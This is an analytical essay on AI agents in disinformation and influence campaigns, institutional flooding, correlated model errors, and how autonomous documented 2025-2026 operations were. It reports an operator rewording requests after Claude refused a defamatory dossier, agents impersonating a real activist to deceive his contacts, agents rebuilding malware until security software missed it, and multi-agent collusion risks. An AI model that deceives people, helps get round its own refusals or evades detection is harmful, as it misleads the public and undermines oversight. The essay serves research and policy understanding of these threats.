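The warnings returned two years later, when models were far more capable. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appeared a month before the US midterm elections of 3 November. In mid-October, American officials and researchers said in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) that hostile states might use AI to target the vote, although it was not clear that they were already doing so.

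Early assessments again found little effect. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that after heavy losses, Republican strategists were still working out how to use AI in advertisements. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won the Senate race in Texas. However, the advertisements came largely from open political campaigns, not covert networks, and a candidate can win despite losing some votes to a fake. *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA nine days after the vote, also covers foreign campaigns. The experts it quotes suggest that the harm may be deeper divisions and lower trust.

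Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, describes in *After the Vote* how thousands of accounts spread rumours of fraud on election day, treating power cuts and faulty machines at polling stations as a plot against Republican voters. The rumours faded considerably after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later questioned the voting machines himself, but the company saw no wider revival of the rumours and no disruptive protests. One episode cannot establish that his statement caused the decline, but it fits Simon and Altay's argument that well-known politicians matter more than anonymous posts.

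These assessments date from the first weeks after the vote, and none of them measures exposure and opinion the way Eady and colleagues did for 2016. They rule out an obvious upheaval but could have missed a small shift in a close race.

### What the null results leave open

Someone who fears swarms can accept almost all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because the evidence comes from crude networks. The Internet Research Agency relied on paid staff, and most of the others relied on repetition. Their failure does not show that accounts that remember people, reply to them and adapt would also fail.

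Ichikawa and colleagues searched for repeated wording, and they acknowledge that their method misses networks that vary their text, as AI can. Elmas and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs of accounts. Both studies therefore describe the networks that are easiest to catch, which may also be the least effective. But anyone could use this objection to explain away any null result, since there may always be networks that nobody has found.

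Attention and trust may be scarce partly because building a following takes labour, which agents could do cheaply. If so, AI would make both easier to win, and past failures would be a poor guide. Simon and Altay doubt that familiarity would bring much influence. They point out that there is little evidence of people changing their politics to match a romantic partner's, and ask why an AI agent would do better. That is a good reason to doubt that swarms will convert committed voters, but it is less reassuring about people with no firm view, or about an operator who only wants to keep a topic in the news.

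Chatbots may offer a different way around the bottleneck, because a person who asks one a question is already paying attention. On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's false claims. The audience looks limited for now. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. However, people may also see AI answers in ordinary search results.

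The other main reply is that many operators are not trying to change votes. In PolitiFact's *Russian influence operations intensified*, Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, says that Russia wants to undermine American institutions and simply tries harder at election time. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University say that operators may instead want to change what people talk about. They followed 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of the posts on X about Zelenskyy in the week after its launch. Linvill argues that politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion.

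This result weakens the claim that fakes go unnoticed, but the researchers chose well-documented stories and may have missed less successful ones. Counting posts also does not show how many people believed a story or trusted Ukraine less because of it. Storm-1516 had to spread its stories through influencers who already had audiences, which is consistent with the bottleneck argument.

The sceptics therefore have a strong case that a larger volume of fakes will not by itself change elections. Their case is weaker for agents that can earn an audience of their own, and their evidence mostly does not measure the effect on trust. DiResta has good reason to treat the influence of these campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

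## The case that markets and institutions are more exposed than voters

Sceptics about swarms argue that fakes struggle to win attention and trust. That protects voters, who can scroll past a post, but not a trading program that reacts to headlines or a court clerk who has to open every claim. On the third view, markets and institutions are therefore more exposed than voters.

Several writers hold parts of this view. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, points out that many processes in society work only because people are limited in number and ability. Its example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* makes a similar argument about writing, which used to take enough effort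 to limit how much institutions received. In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories because so many submissions were written by AI.

Among legal scholars, Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, applies the argument to courts, where AI cuts the cost of filing while judges' time remains limited. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go furthest and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", but for different reasons. They think AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other, which could happen even if nobody flooded institutions with submissions.

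### Markets that act before anyone checks

On most stock exchanges, traders post standing offers to buy or sell. When public news changes what a share is worth, all the offers for it are out of date at once, and the first trader to reach the exchange can still deal at the old price. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes this race as a prisoner's dilemma. If two firms stay slow, both keep their profits, but if only one invests in speed, it profits from the other's outdated offers. So both invest, competition removes the gains, and ordinary investors pay through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

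Firms have the same reason not to check the news. A firm that stops to ask whether a headline is true will trade after the firms that don't. It loses money whenever the headline is true, which is most of the time, and a forger can take advantage of that. Language models give forgers more opportunities because they let programs trade on text as well as numbers. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 studies of systems that turn market information into orders, although the tests include backtests and simulations as well as live trading.

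Speed also leaves people little time to step in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and high-speed trading programs amplified a fall they had not started. But anyone who realises that a price rests on a fake can make money by trading against it. It may therefore be easy to distort a price for a few minutes but hard to keep it distorted for a week.

### Cheap to send, costly to read

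Public offices have the opposite problem, since they are slow and have to read what they receive. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar problem in academic publishing, where, by one estimate, producing a conference paper entirely by machine costs about two dollars, while a careful review takes an expert several hours.

Suppose an office can handle 500 submissions a day and receives 400, all genuine. If agents start sending another 2,000 a day, the office receives 2,400, clears 500 and falls 1,900 further behind each day. After ten days the backlog is 19,000, which would take 38 days to clear even if nothing else arrived. Only one submission in six is genuine, so staff who take them in order deal with about 83 genuine ones a day, down from 400.

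Any number of extra submissions above 100 a day, not just 2,000, produces a queue that never stops growing, so an office's exposure depends heavily on its spare capacity. Many offices have little. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) attribute this to tight budgets, inefficiency and legal duties to keep overheads low.

A filter would have to remove 1,900 of the 2,000 agent submissions, or 95%, to stop the queue growing. If it also rejected 5% of the genuine ones, it would turn away 20 people a day. If the agents doubled their output, the same filter would let 200 of their submissions through and the queue would start growing again.

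Many of the agents' submissions would have merit, although the example treats them all as worthless. People tend to apply for something when they expect the benefit to be worth the effort. A one-in-ten chance of $200 is worth $20 on average, which hardly justifies a day of filling in forms but does justify five minutes with an agent. Making applications easier therefore brings in weak claims, along with good claims that people had given up on. There could be many of these good claims. Arbel cites an estimate that about 120 million legal problems go unresolved in the United States every year.

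Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that offer people money and have relied on complicated procedures to limit demand, such as courts and tax offices. Some of that difficulty has also protected people from being sued. According to Arbel, companies that buy old debts rarely sue for less than $500 because it isn't worth the trouble. Agents could make these smaller lawsuits worthwhile by reducing the work involved.

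### Many agents, one mistake

Few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models and to share those models' biases, weaknesses and security holes.

Suppose 100 trading firms each use an agent that misreads one announcement in 100. If the agents make their mistakes independently, on average one firm misreads each announcement, and the other 99 can trade against it. If all the firms use the same model, they all misread the same announcements, and no firm is left to trade against the mistake. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases, so no firm sees a reason to switch models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the general result to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still do more harm overall than noisier, independent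 judgements.

Offices face this problem both from the models they use and from the models the public uses. If several agencies screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. If a popular model gets a benefit rule wrong, thousands of people could send one office the same mistaken claim.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula used earlier for synthetic consensus, any number of forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent ones.

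That figure probably overstates how much the models share a flaw. If two sensible forecasters both give a 20% chance to something that then happens, they are wrong in the same direction, but neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader objection that the result depends on what the analyst counts as independence and on the choice of models and questions. Models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For a market, the reason for the agreement hardly matters, because if every agent sells at once, the price falls whether they share a flaw or merely read the same news.

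### Harm without a culprit

Much of this harm can occur without a malicious operator. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, based on their objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but get in each other's way. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each model followed its rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

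When agents with different goals conflict, they end up with a worse result than they could have reached together. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which agents shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. An office's staff time is also a shared resource. Each applicant gains by sending one more letter, but the extra letters make everyone wait longer.

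Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, and it includes tacit collusion between sellers. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent misleads others about market conditions |
| Network effects | Small changes spread through the links between agents | News articles lose accuracy as one model after another rewrites them |
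| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices reward bad behaviour | Agents that compete for a limited resource become more aggressive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Programs sell because prices are falling, which pushes prices down further |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | A Soviet system would have launched nuclear missiles automatically if an attack disabled the country's leaders |
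| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several agents each carry out one innocent step in making a dangerous chemical |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new ways in | One manipulated agent passes harmful instructions to the next |

Blame is hard to assign in such cases. Suppose the 2,000 extra submissions come from 2,000 people, each with one honest request. It would be absurd to punish anyone for taking about a minute of the office's eight-hour day. Most of the 84 suspected floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected similarly involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Some of the growth may have little to do with AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that people are filing more federal lawsuits partly because the agencies that used to sue on their behalf have cut back.

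Liability law does not easily solve the problem either. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the user nor the developer of an agent could have expected the harm, neither may be liable. Courts can sometimes hold several parties jointly responsible, but that is hard to imagine with 2,000 strangers. In practice, whoever sets the rules of the office or the exchange has to prevent the harm. The difficulty of assigning responsibility also means that a malicious operator can hide among the others.

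### Fees, identity checks, trading halts and appeals

The best reason to doubt the third view is that markets and offices already have defences. Exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, as happened in 2010. Offices charge fees, check identities and limit how often one person can apply, and people can appeal against wrong decisions. Schmitz and colleagues, who are among those raising the alarm, think such measures will probably stop most floods and that a sudden collapse is unlikely. Pauses and fees can't protect voters from lies in the same way, so voters may be the more exposed group.

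But many of these defences work by keeping people out. Suppose a fee stops all 2,000 agent submissions and also deters a quarter of the genuine applicants. The office now receives 300 submissions a day and has no queue, but 100 people a day, probably the poorer ones, go without something they may be entitled to. Arbel calls such measures "legal thermostats", because courts turn them up when too many cases arrive. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2007 and 2009, required plaintiffs to show at the outset that their claims were plausible. The change had little effect on filings except among people without lawyers. AI was supposed to help these people by giving them the kind of assistance that richer people have always been able to buy.

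Other defences have gaps. An identity check stops one operator from posing as 2,000 people, but it doesn't reduce the submissions from 2,000 real people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a cap on the number of submissions encourages longer ones. If each takes twice as long to read, 500 submissions are as much work as 1,000 shorter ones. Agents can also write appeals, which are themselves submissions.

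Trading halts begin only after prices have moved a long way, so a fake that shifts one share's price slightly for ten minutes doesn't trigger them. Exchanges could remove the reward for speed by collecting orders over a short interval and executing them together, but prices would then respond more slowly to real news. Aldridge reports that when Taiwan's stock exchange gave up this system in 2020, trading in small and medium-sized companies became noticeably more efficient.

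Offices can also use AI themselves, as Arbel wants courts to do. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical model of academic journals, shows that faster checking shortens the wait only if it adds capacity more quickly than easier writing adds submissions. An office that relies on one of the popular AI models would also take on that model's blind spots.

The reply supports only a weaker version of the third view, in which most offices keep running but serve fewer people. This is far less severe than Hartzog and Silbey's death sentence. It is plausible mainly because an office with a payment system can raise its fees almost at once, while redesigning a service can take years. Officials who wait for a flood before acting may therefore have few options besides higher fees.

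## How autonomous the operations caught in 2025 and 2026 were

Everyone agrees that influence operations use AI, but they disagree about how much of the work agents already do by themselves. The warnings about swarms concern networks that need few people, while most of the sceptics' evidence comes from networks that relied on paid staff or simple scripts.

An operation has roughly six stages: choosing the aim, inventing the personas, opening the accounts, writing the posts, publishing them, and adapting to the audience's reaction or lack of one. Operators can automate any of these stages and do the rest themselves.

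Operators can also automate a stage without making it autonomous. An agent is autonomous at a stage to the extent that it decides what to do next, and a scripted bot makes no such decisions. One person with a good script can therefore publish thousands of posts with hardly any autonomy involved.

### Steps taken in 2025

Anthropic's first threat report, from March 2025, described a company that sold influence to political clients and ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the personas' comments, as models had done in earlier operations, and also decided when an account should like, share or comment on a real user's post, based on whether the post suited that persona's politics. People chose the clients and the aims but left many of the small decisions to Claude. Anthropic has since disrupted operations that it considers larger and more sophisticated.

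In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in the New York Times about internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe a system that follows public debate, builds profiles of individuals and uses believable personas to send them tailored messages. GoLaxy had collected material on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The researchers connected the company to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not to any in the United States. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or profiling people.

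If GoLaxy's system works as described, it covers most of the six stages. But internal company documents can describe plans and sales promises as well as finished products, so these are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build than of what it ran.

Other Chinese operations that year look much simpler. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes 11 fake news sites and 16 matching social media accounts found by the research company Graphika. They followed the posting schedule of CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, almost to the minute, so it is very unlikely that agents were choosing when to post.

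### The New York Times investigation

The New York Times reported much greater autonomy on 18 September 2026. American officials told the newspaper that agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating their messages, and that this was one of the first times anyone had used Chinese models in this way. According to The Jerusalem Post's article on the investigation, *NYT*, intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. Walla's Hebrew-language article on the same findings, *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), adds that the Iranian network posed as American citizens.

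The best-supported case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Times reported that the company used agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts in an attempt to influence political debate before the Israeli elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, confirmed part of this on the record. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given autonomous agents control of them, although only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign and described it as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

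His statement is useful evidence that agents were running the company's fake accounts, because admitting it was awkward for the company. His explanation of their purpose deserves more caution, since it is the one that best protects the company. Posting on both sides of an argument would suit an experiment, but also an attempt to provoke reactions from both camps.

Sellek's description of IntelEye also differs from the general description of the campaigns, because the company bought its agents' accounts instead of having the agents open them. Nine out of ten of these accounts turned out to be useless, which suggests that IntelEye had more trouble getting working accounts than finding something to post.

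The claims about Iran and China, including that agents opened the accounts and ran the campaigns from start to finish, rest largely on unnamed officials. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, spoke to the Times under his own name, but about what agents can do and how common such campaigns may become. The officials may well be right, since intelligence agencies can see things that outsiders cannot. But agents could carry out "every stage" of a campaign and still take direction from people. An agent that opens an account, writes posts and publishes them may still be following daily talking points from an office in Tehran.

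Even people with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude. This is evidence against the networks already having the skills that the *Science* article on swarms describes. They could still have been autonomous, because an agent can act without help and do the job badly.

### What Meta saw on its own platforms

Meta's threat report of August 2026, published a month before the Times investigation, describes what looks like the same Iranian network. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to work with them. Some of the content was made with AI, but Meta does not mention agents.

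The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. A Meta spokesperson said none of the recipients agreed to collaborate.

The two descriptions match in country, disguise, platform and timing, but this does not prove they concern the same network. In late 2025 Meta removed another Iranian operation that used fake personas on Instagram to reach Americans, which it described in its previous report, from March 2026, so Iran evidently attempts this more than once a year.

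If both descriptions are of the same network, both could be true. Meta can see when and from where an account logs in and what it posts, but it may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is operating the browser. The network may also have been larger on other platforms. But a handful of people could easily manage 35 accounts by hand, so the activity Meta described could have happened without agents.

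Meta does report automation when it finds it. It removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts from an Israeli network, which it believes was an influence-for-hire business with several clients. People set up the main accounts, which posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries from France to Angola. A second layer of fake accounts commented on their posts to make them look popular. The operators called this "Mother-Child".

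The comment accounts were automated through a connection to a commercial AI platform, which wrote remarks relevant to each post. This is a real but narrow advance on a bot that repeats stored text, because people had decided which politicians to attack and in which country.

The evidence does not support identifying this network with IntelEye's, although both came from Israel and had about 1,000 accounts. IntelEye's agents posted about Israeli politics, but Israel is not among the eight target countries Meta lists. Meta does not name a company, so the network could also belong to the second Israeli firm in the investigation or to neither firm.

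Meta found some use of generative AI in all the networks in its August report, ranging from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. It regards the automation of both writing and distribution as perhaps the most important technical change. But it had not yet seen criminals or propagandists use agents "extensively at scale", and it believes human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation.

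The same report contains many signs of human labour. Two Russian operations used the same outside contractor, and freelancers appear to have run another. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use once they had aged. Operators who can buy accounts like these have little reason to build agents to open them.

Two Six Technologies similarly found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese operators on X were not widely using agents to create accounts and were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skills, or that X may be good at keeping agents out.

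This seems to contradict the American officials, but the two findings may concern different accounts. Two Six looked for accounts that at least sometimes openly favoured Russia or China, or opposed Ukraine, and that stayed active over time. Its study would have excluded a Chinese network posing as Americans who discuss only American politics, as well as Iran's network.

### Operations seen from the inside

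AI companies can see the instructions that operators give their models, which Meta cannot. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one of the least autonomous operations, a Chinese campaign against American data centres. The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private company working for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT at almost every stage, but it helped only when they asked it to. They requested short comments and cartoons about rising electricity prices, specifying the angle and often the news article to use. They also had it write code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms, and polish their work reports.

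The three operations from Anthropic's September 2026 report that matter most here gave more of the work to software, in very different ways.

The most autonomous operation was run by a network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an agent platform called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. An operator gave the agent the identity of a real activist and had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realise that AI was involved.

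The network also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of individual Iranians. It sorted them by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest record. At least once, the impersonation accounts sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

An agent that answers a stranger has to adapt to whatever the stranger says, so this network had autonomy at a stage where the others had little. But it operated within an ordinary organisation. A committee approved material, staff corrected it and passed it to managers, and people kept updating the rules in the agent's memory. At least four of these people worked for the opposition's official media. It is not clear how often anyone checked a message before the agent sent it, which matters more for judging autonomy than how many people worked on the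 operation.

In the Malaysian case, a technology company in Istanbul used Claude mostly to write the software for a commercial platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts. The company advertised the platform as "military-grade". The software combined census data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. It also made new accounts look established before using them, and ran a fake news site whose articles Claude had rewritten from real ones.

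A user of the platform could set the number of artificial views for each politician. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the sitting prime minister. The platform tracked likes and views, so it had the data it needed to adjust its own behaviour, but the evidence shows a person making that choice on a dashboard. Claude refused some requests, including one for a defamatory dossier, and the human operator negotiated milder wording to continue, which a fully automated system would have had to do by itself.

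The Bangladeshi operation had the fewest people, since one man in a rural district ran all of it. Each run of his program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, the output of about 100 runs. He rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Other software turned the text into videos and queued them for YouTube.

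This operation shows how few people a propaganda outlet now needs, but no part of it adapted to its audience, so it hardly counts as a swarm.

The hacking cases in Anthropic's report also make it harder to argue that models are incapable of more autonomy. A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security software recognised the group's tools. When it did, the agents rebuilt the tools until the software no longer recognised them. Other hackers let groups of agents attack several victims in parallel for hours or days.

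Feedback may explain the difference, since an agent can find out within seconds whether security software has blocked a file, but not whether a reader has changed her mind. An operator could build a feedback loop around likes and views instead, but none of the three Claude operations clearly did so.

### Who did what

The table divides the work between people and software. "Software" means a program that follows fixed steps, and "AI" means a model that writes or makes decisions, either within such a program or on request. "Unclear" means the public evidence does not establish who or what did the work.

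| Operation | Aim | Personas | Opening accounts | Writing | Posting | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire network, March 2025 | People | AI, for the operator | Unclear | AI | Software, with AI choosing when | AI, one post at a time |
| Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to US officials | People | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents | Unclear |
| IntelEye, according to its co-founder | People | Unclear | Company bought them | Agents | Agents | Unclear |
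| Iranian network of 35 accounts | People | People | Unclear | People and AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Israeli "Mother-Child" network | People | People | Unclear | AI, for the comments | Software, for the comments | AI, one comment at a time |
| Chinese campaign against data centres | People | People | Unclear | AI, on request | Unclear, some automation | People |
| Iranian exile network | People | AI, on instruction | Unclear | Agent, with human review | Agent and software | Agent in conversations, people for the rules |
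| Malaysian platform | People | Unclear | Unclear | AI | Software | People, on a dashboard |
| Bangladeshi pipeline | One man | None found | Unclear | AI | Software | None found |

In every case, people chose the aim and AI did at least some of the writing. The operations differ mainly in what happened between those two steps. The only claims that agents opened accounts come from unnamed officials. Where AI adapted, it chose a reply to one post or one person. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that agents noticed a whole campaign was failing and changed its message or targets.

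People also directed two other operations in Anthropic's report, the French agency behind about 70 fake news sites and the Emirati operation that wrote testimony for the United Nations. Both used Claude mainly to produce text.

### Whether any of them was a swarm

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. This is compatible with the Times investigation, which had already appeared. The officials' claims are not clear evidence until someone outside government can check them. The Iranian exile network does not meet the demanding standard of full autonomy because of its committee. And 1,000 accounts that mostly failed to get attention are "at scale" only in a modest sense.

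Their study's definition of a swarm is a more useful test than full autonomy. Like the definition in the *Science* article, it requires lasting identities, coordination and adaptation, but it also requires the agents to divide tasks among themselves. It does not require harm, so a network of agents can meet it without persuading anyone.

The exile network had lasting identities, coordination and some adaptation, but it is unclear whether its agents divided the work among themselves. The Malaysian platform had many coordinated accounts, but a program can run 1,000 accounts without containing any agents. IntelEye had several agents, but too little is public to tell whether they remembered anything or worked together. If the officials are right that agents in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns coordinated their own messages, those campaigns would come closest to being networks of AI agents, because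 most of the other cases do not meet that condition.

The researchers expect mixed operations of people and AI to come before fully autonomous swarms. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and judgement, and models would supply volume, translation and consistent personas. Every operation in the table fits this description to some degree, so the forecast already describes 2026 fairly well. This suggests that waiting for proof of full autonomy would mean ignoring most of what operators do.

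The known cases may still be unrepresentative. Anthropic reports the most notable and novel misuse it finds, which makes the typical operation look more advanced than it is. But operators who want agents to work without interference have good reason to avoid Claude and ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy it uncovered earlier, for what planners call "cyber special operations", emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own computers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models of this kind cheaply produced political posts for different personas on ordinary hardware, although nobody has tested them in real coordinated campaigns. The most autonomous networks could therefore be the hardest for AI companies to detect.

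Public evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that agents were running fake accounts by 2026, since IntelEye has admitted it. State-backed groups were probably trying to do the same. It is not known whether any network adapted its strategy without human involvement.

### Records that would settle the question

Each investigator sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can read the prompts but cannot track the material once it leaves Claude. Meta can see the accounts but usually not the model behind them, and outside researchers often have only the public posts. Combining these records would answer most of the open questions.

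The agents' own logs would be the most valuable evidence, because they list each instruction and action with its time and so would show how often a person stepped in. Suppose two networks each publish 10,000 posts a week. In one, staff approve the posts in batches of 50, which takes 200 decisions, or 20 for every 1,000 posts. In the other, a manager writes one instruction a week, or 0.1 for every 1,000 posts. The two might look identical on X, but only the second is close to what the warnings describe. Anthropic could publish a similar figure for the exile network, along with the share of messages that the committee changed or stopped.

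Platforms hold records of registration times, devices and internet addresses that could show whether an agent or people opened a batch of accounts, and whether the accounts later changed hands. For IntelEye, these records would also help to check Sellek's statement that the company bought its accounts.

Researchers need a network's full posting history and the reactions to each post to tell whether it adapted, and a few screenshots in a threat report aren't enough. Agents are probably making the changes if accounts drop a failing subject within minutes at any hour of the night, while staff probably are if the accounts drop it the next working morning.

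Platforms used to give researchers such histories. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls that in October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. The observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, and sometimes found that the evidence did not support the platform's description. Platforms have since become much less open. X, for example, did not explain what most of its roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had been doing.

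American officials could easily release the names of the Iranian accounts they described to the Times. Meta already publishes technical details of the networks it removes so that others can look for them. With the names, anyone could check whether the accounts were Meta's 35. If they were, Meta could re-examine the logins for signs of agents. Otherwise, it would mean that a second network had escaped public notice.

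Open-weight models remain the hardest case, because their developers receive no record of what a downloaded copy does. Any logs the operator keeps are on its own machines or on rented servers. Investigators would have to seize them, obtain a leak or find a company willing to talk, like IntelEye.

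## Whether agents coordinate without being told to

American officials say that agents in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns coordinated their own messages, but have so far offered no public evidence. Those who warn about swarms find the claim plausible because they expect agents to organise themselves, while sceptics expect to find a human plan behind every network.

An operator can give agents a goal, tell them who their teammates are, tell them to help each other, or give them a finished plan. Agents that receive only the goal and work out the rest have organised themselves, even though a person started the campaign.

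### Ten campaigners in a network of fifty

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) tests what happens as agents learn more about their own side. It simulates a small version of X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

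Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, agents saw up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts they followed and half picked at random from the rest. They could then post, comment, reshare, like, follow someone or do nothing. The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each:

- **Common goal:** the campaigners knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- **Teammate awareness:** they also knew the names of the other nine.
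- **Collective decision-making:** every five rounds they also reviewed their results in a private channel, and each proposed three recommendations. A separate "orchestrator" agent merged these into a list of five and sent it back.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reshares that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaigners' comments that went to each other | 48% | 63% | 65% |
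| Density (share of possible links between campaigners that existed) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity (how often links ran both ways) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what two campaigners reshared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| All original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

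On most measures, knowing the teammates' names increased coordination nearly as much as holding meetings. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents need neither a leader nor a discussion to coordinate. The reasons the agents gave are consistent with this conclusion. One agent's stated reason to reshare a post was that "it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

However, the paper's main text says that no version gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, while its appendix says the teammate prompt adds "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the jump between the first two columns shows agents following an instruction rather than organising themselves.

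The common-goal version is therefore the cleanest test. Even there, 82% of the campaigners' reshares went to each other, although the other campaigners were only nine of the 49 accounts each could have reshared. This is weak evidence of coordination, because an agent looking for posts that praised its candidate would mostly have found them among the other nine without any plan. The similarity of the campaigners' posts is also weak evidence, because they all ran on one model with one brief, while the ordinary agents, whose posts scored about 0.62 for similarity, had different personalities and opposing politics.

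Coordination also connected the campaigners to each other more than it widened their audience. Ordinary agents reshared the campaigners' posts more often, but they still commented only about once for every three posts, and the audience did not become more diverse. The researchers ran each version only three times and did not test whether the differences in density or hashtag use were statistically significant.

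### Conventions that nobody proposed

A simple game is a purer test, because its players had no shared campaign. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

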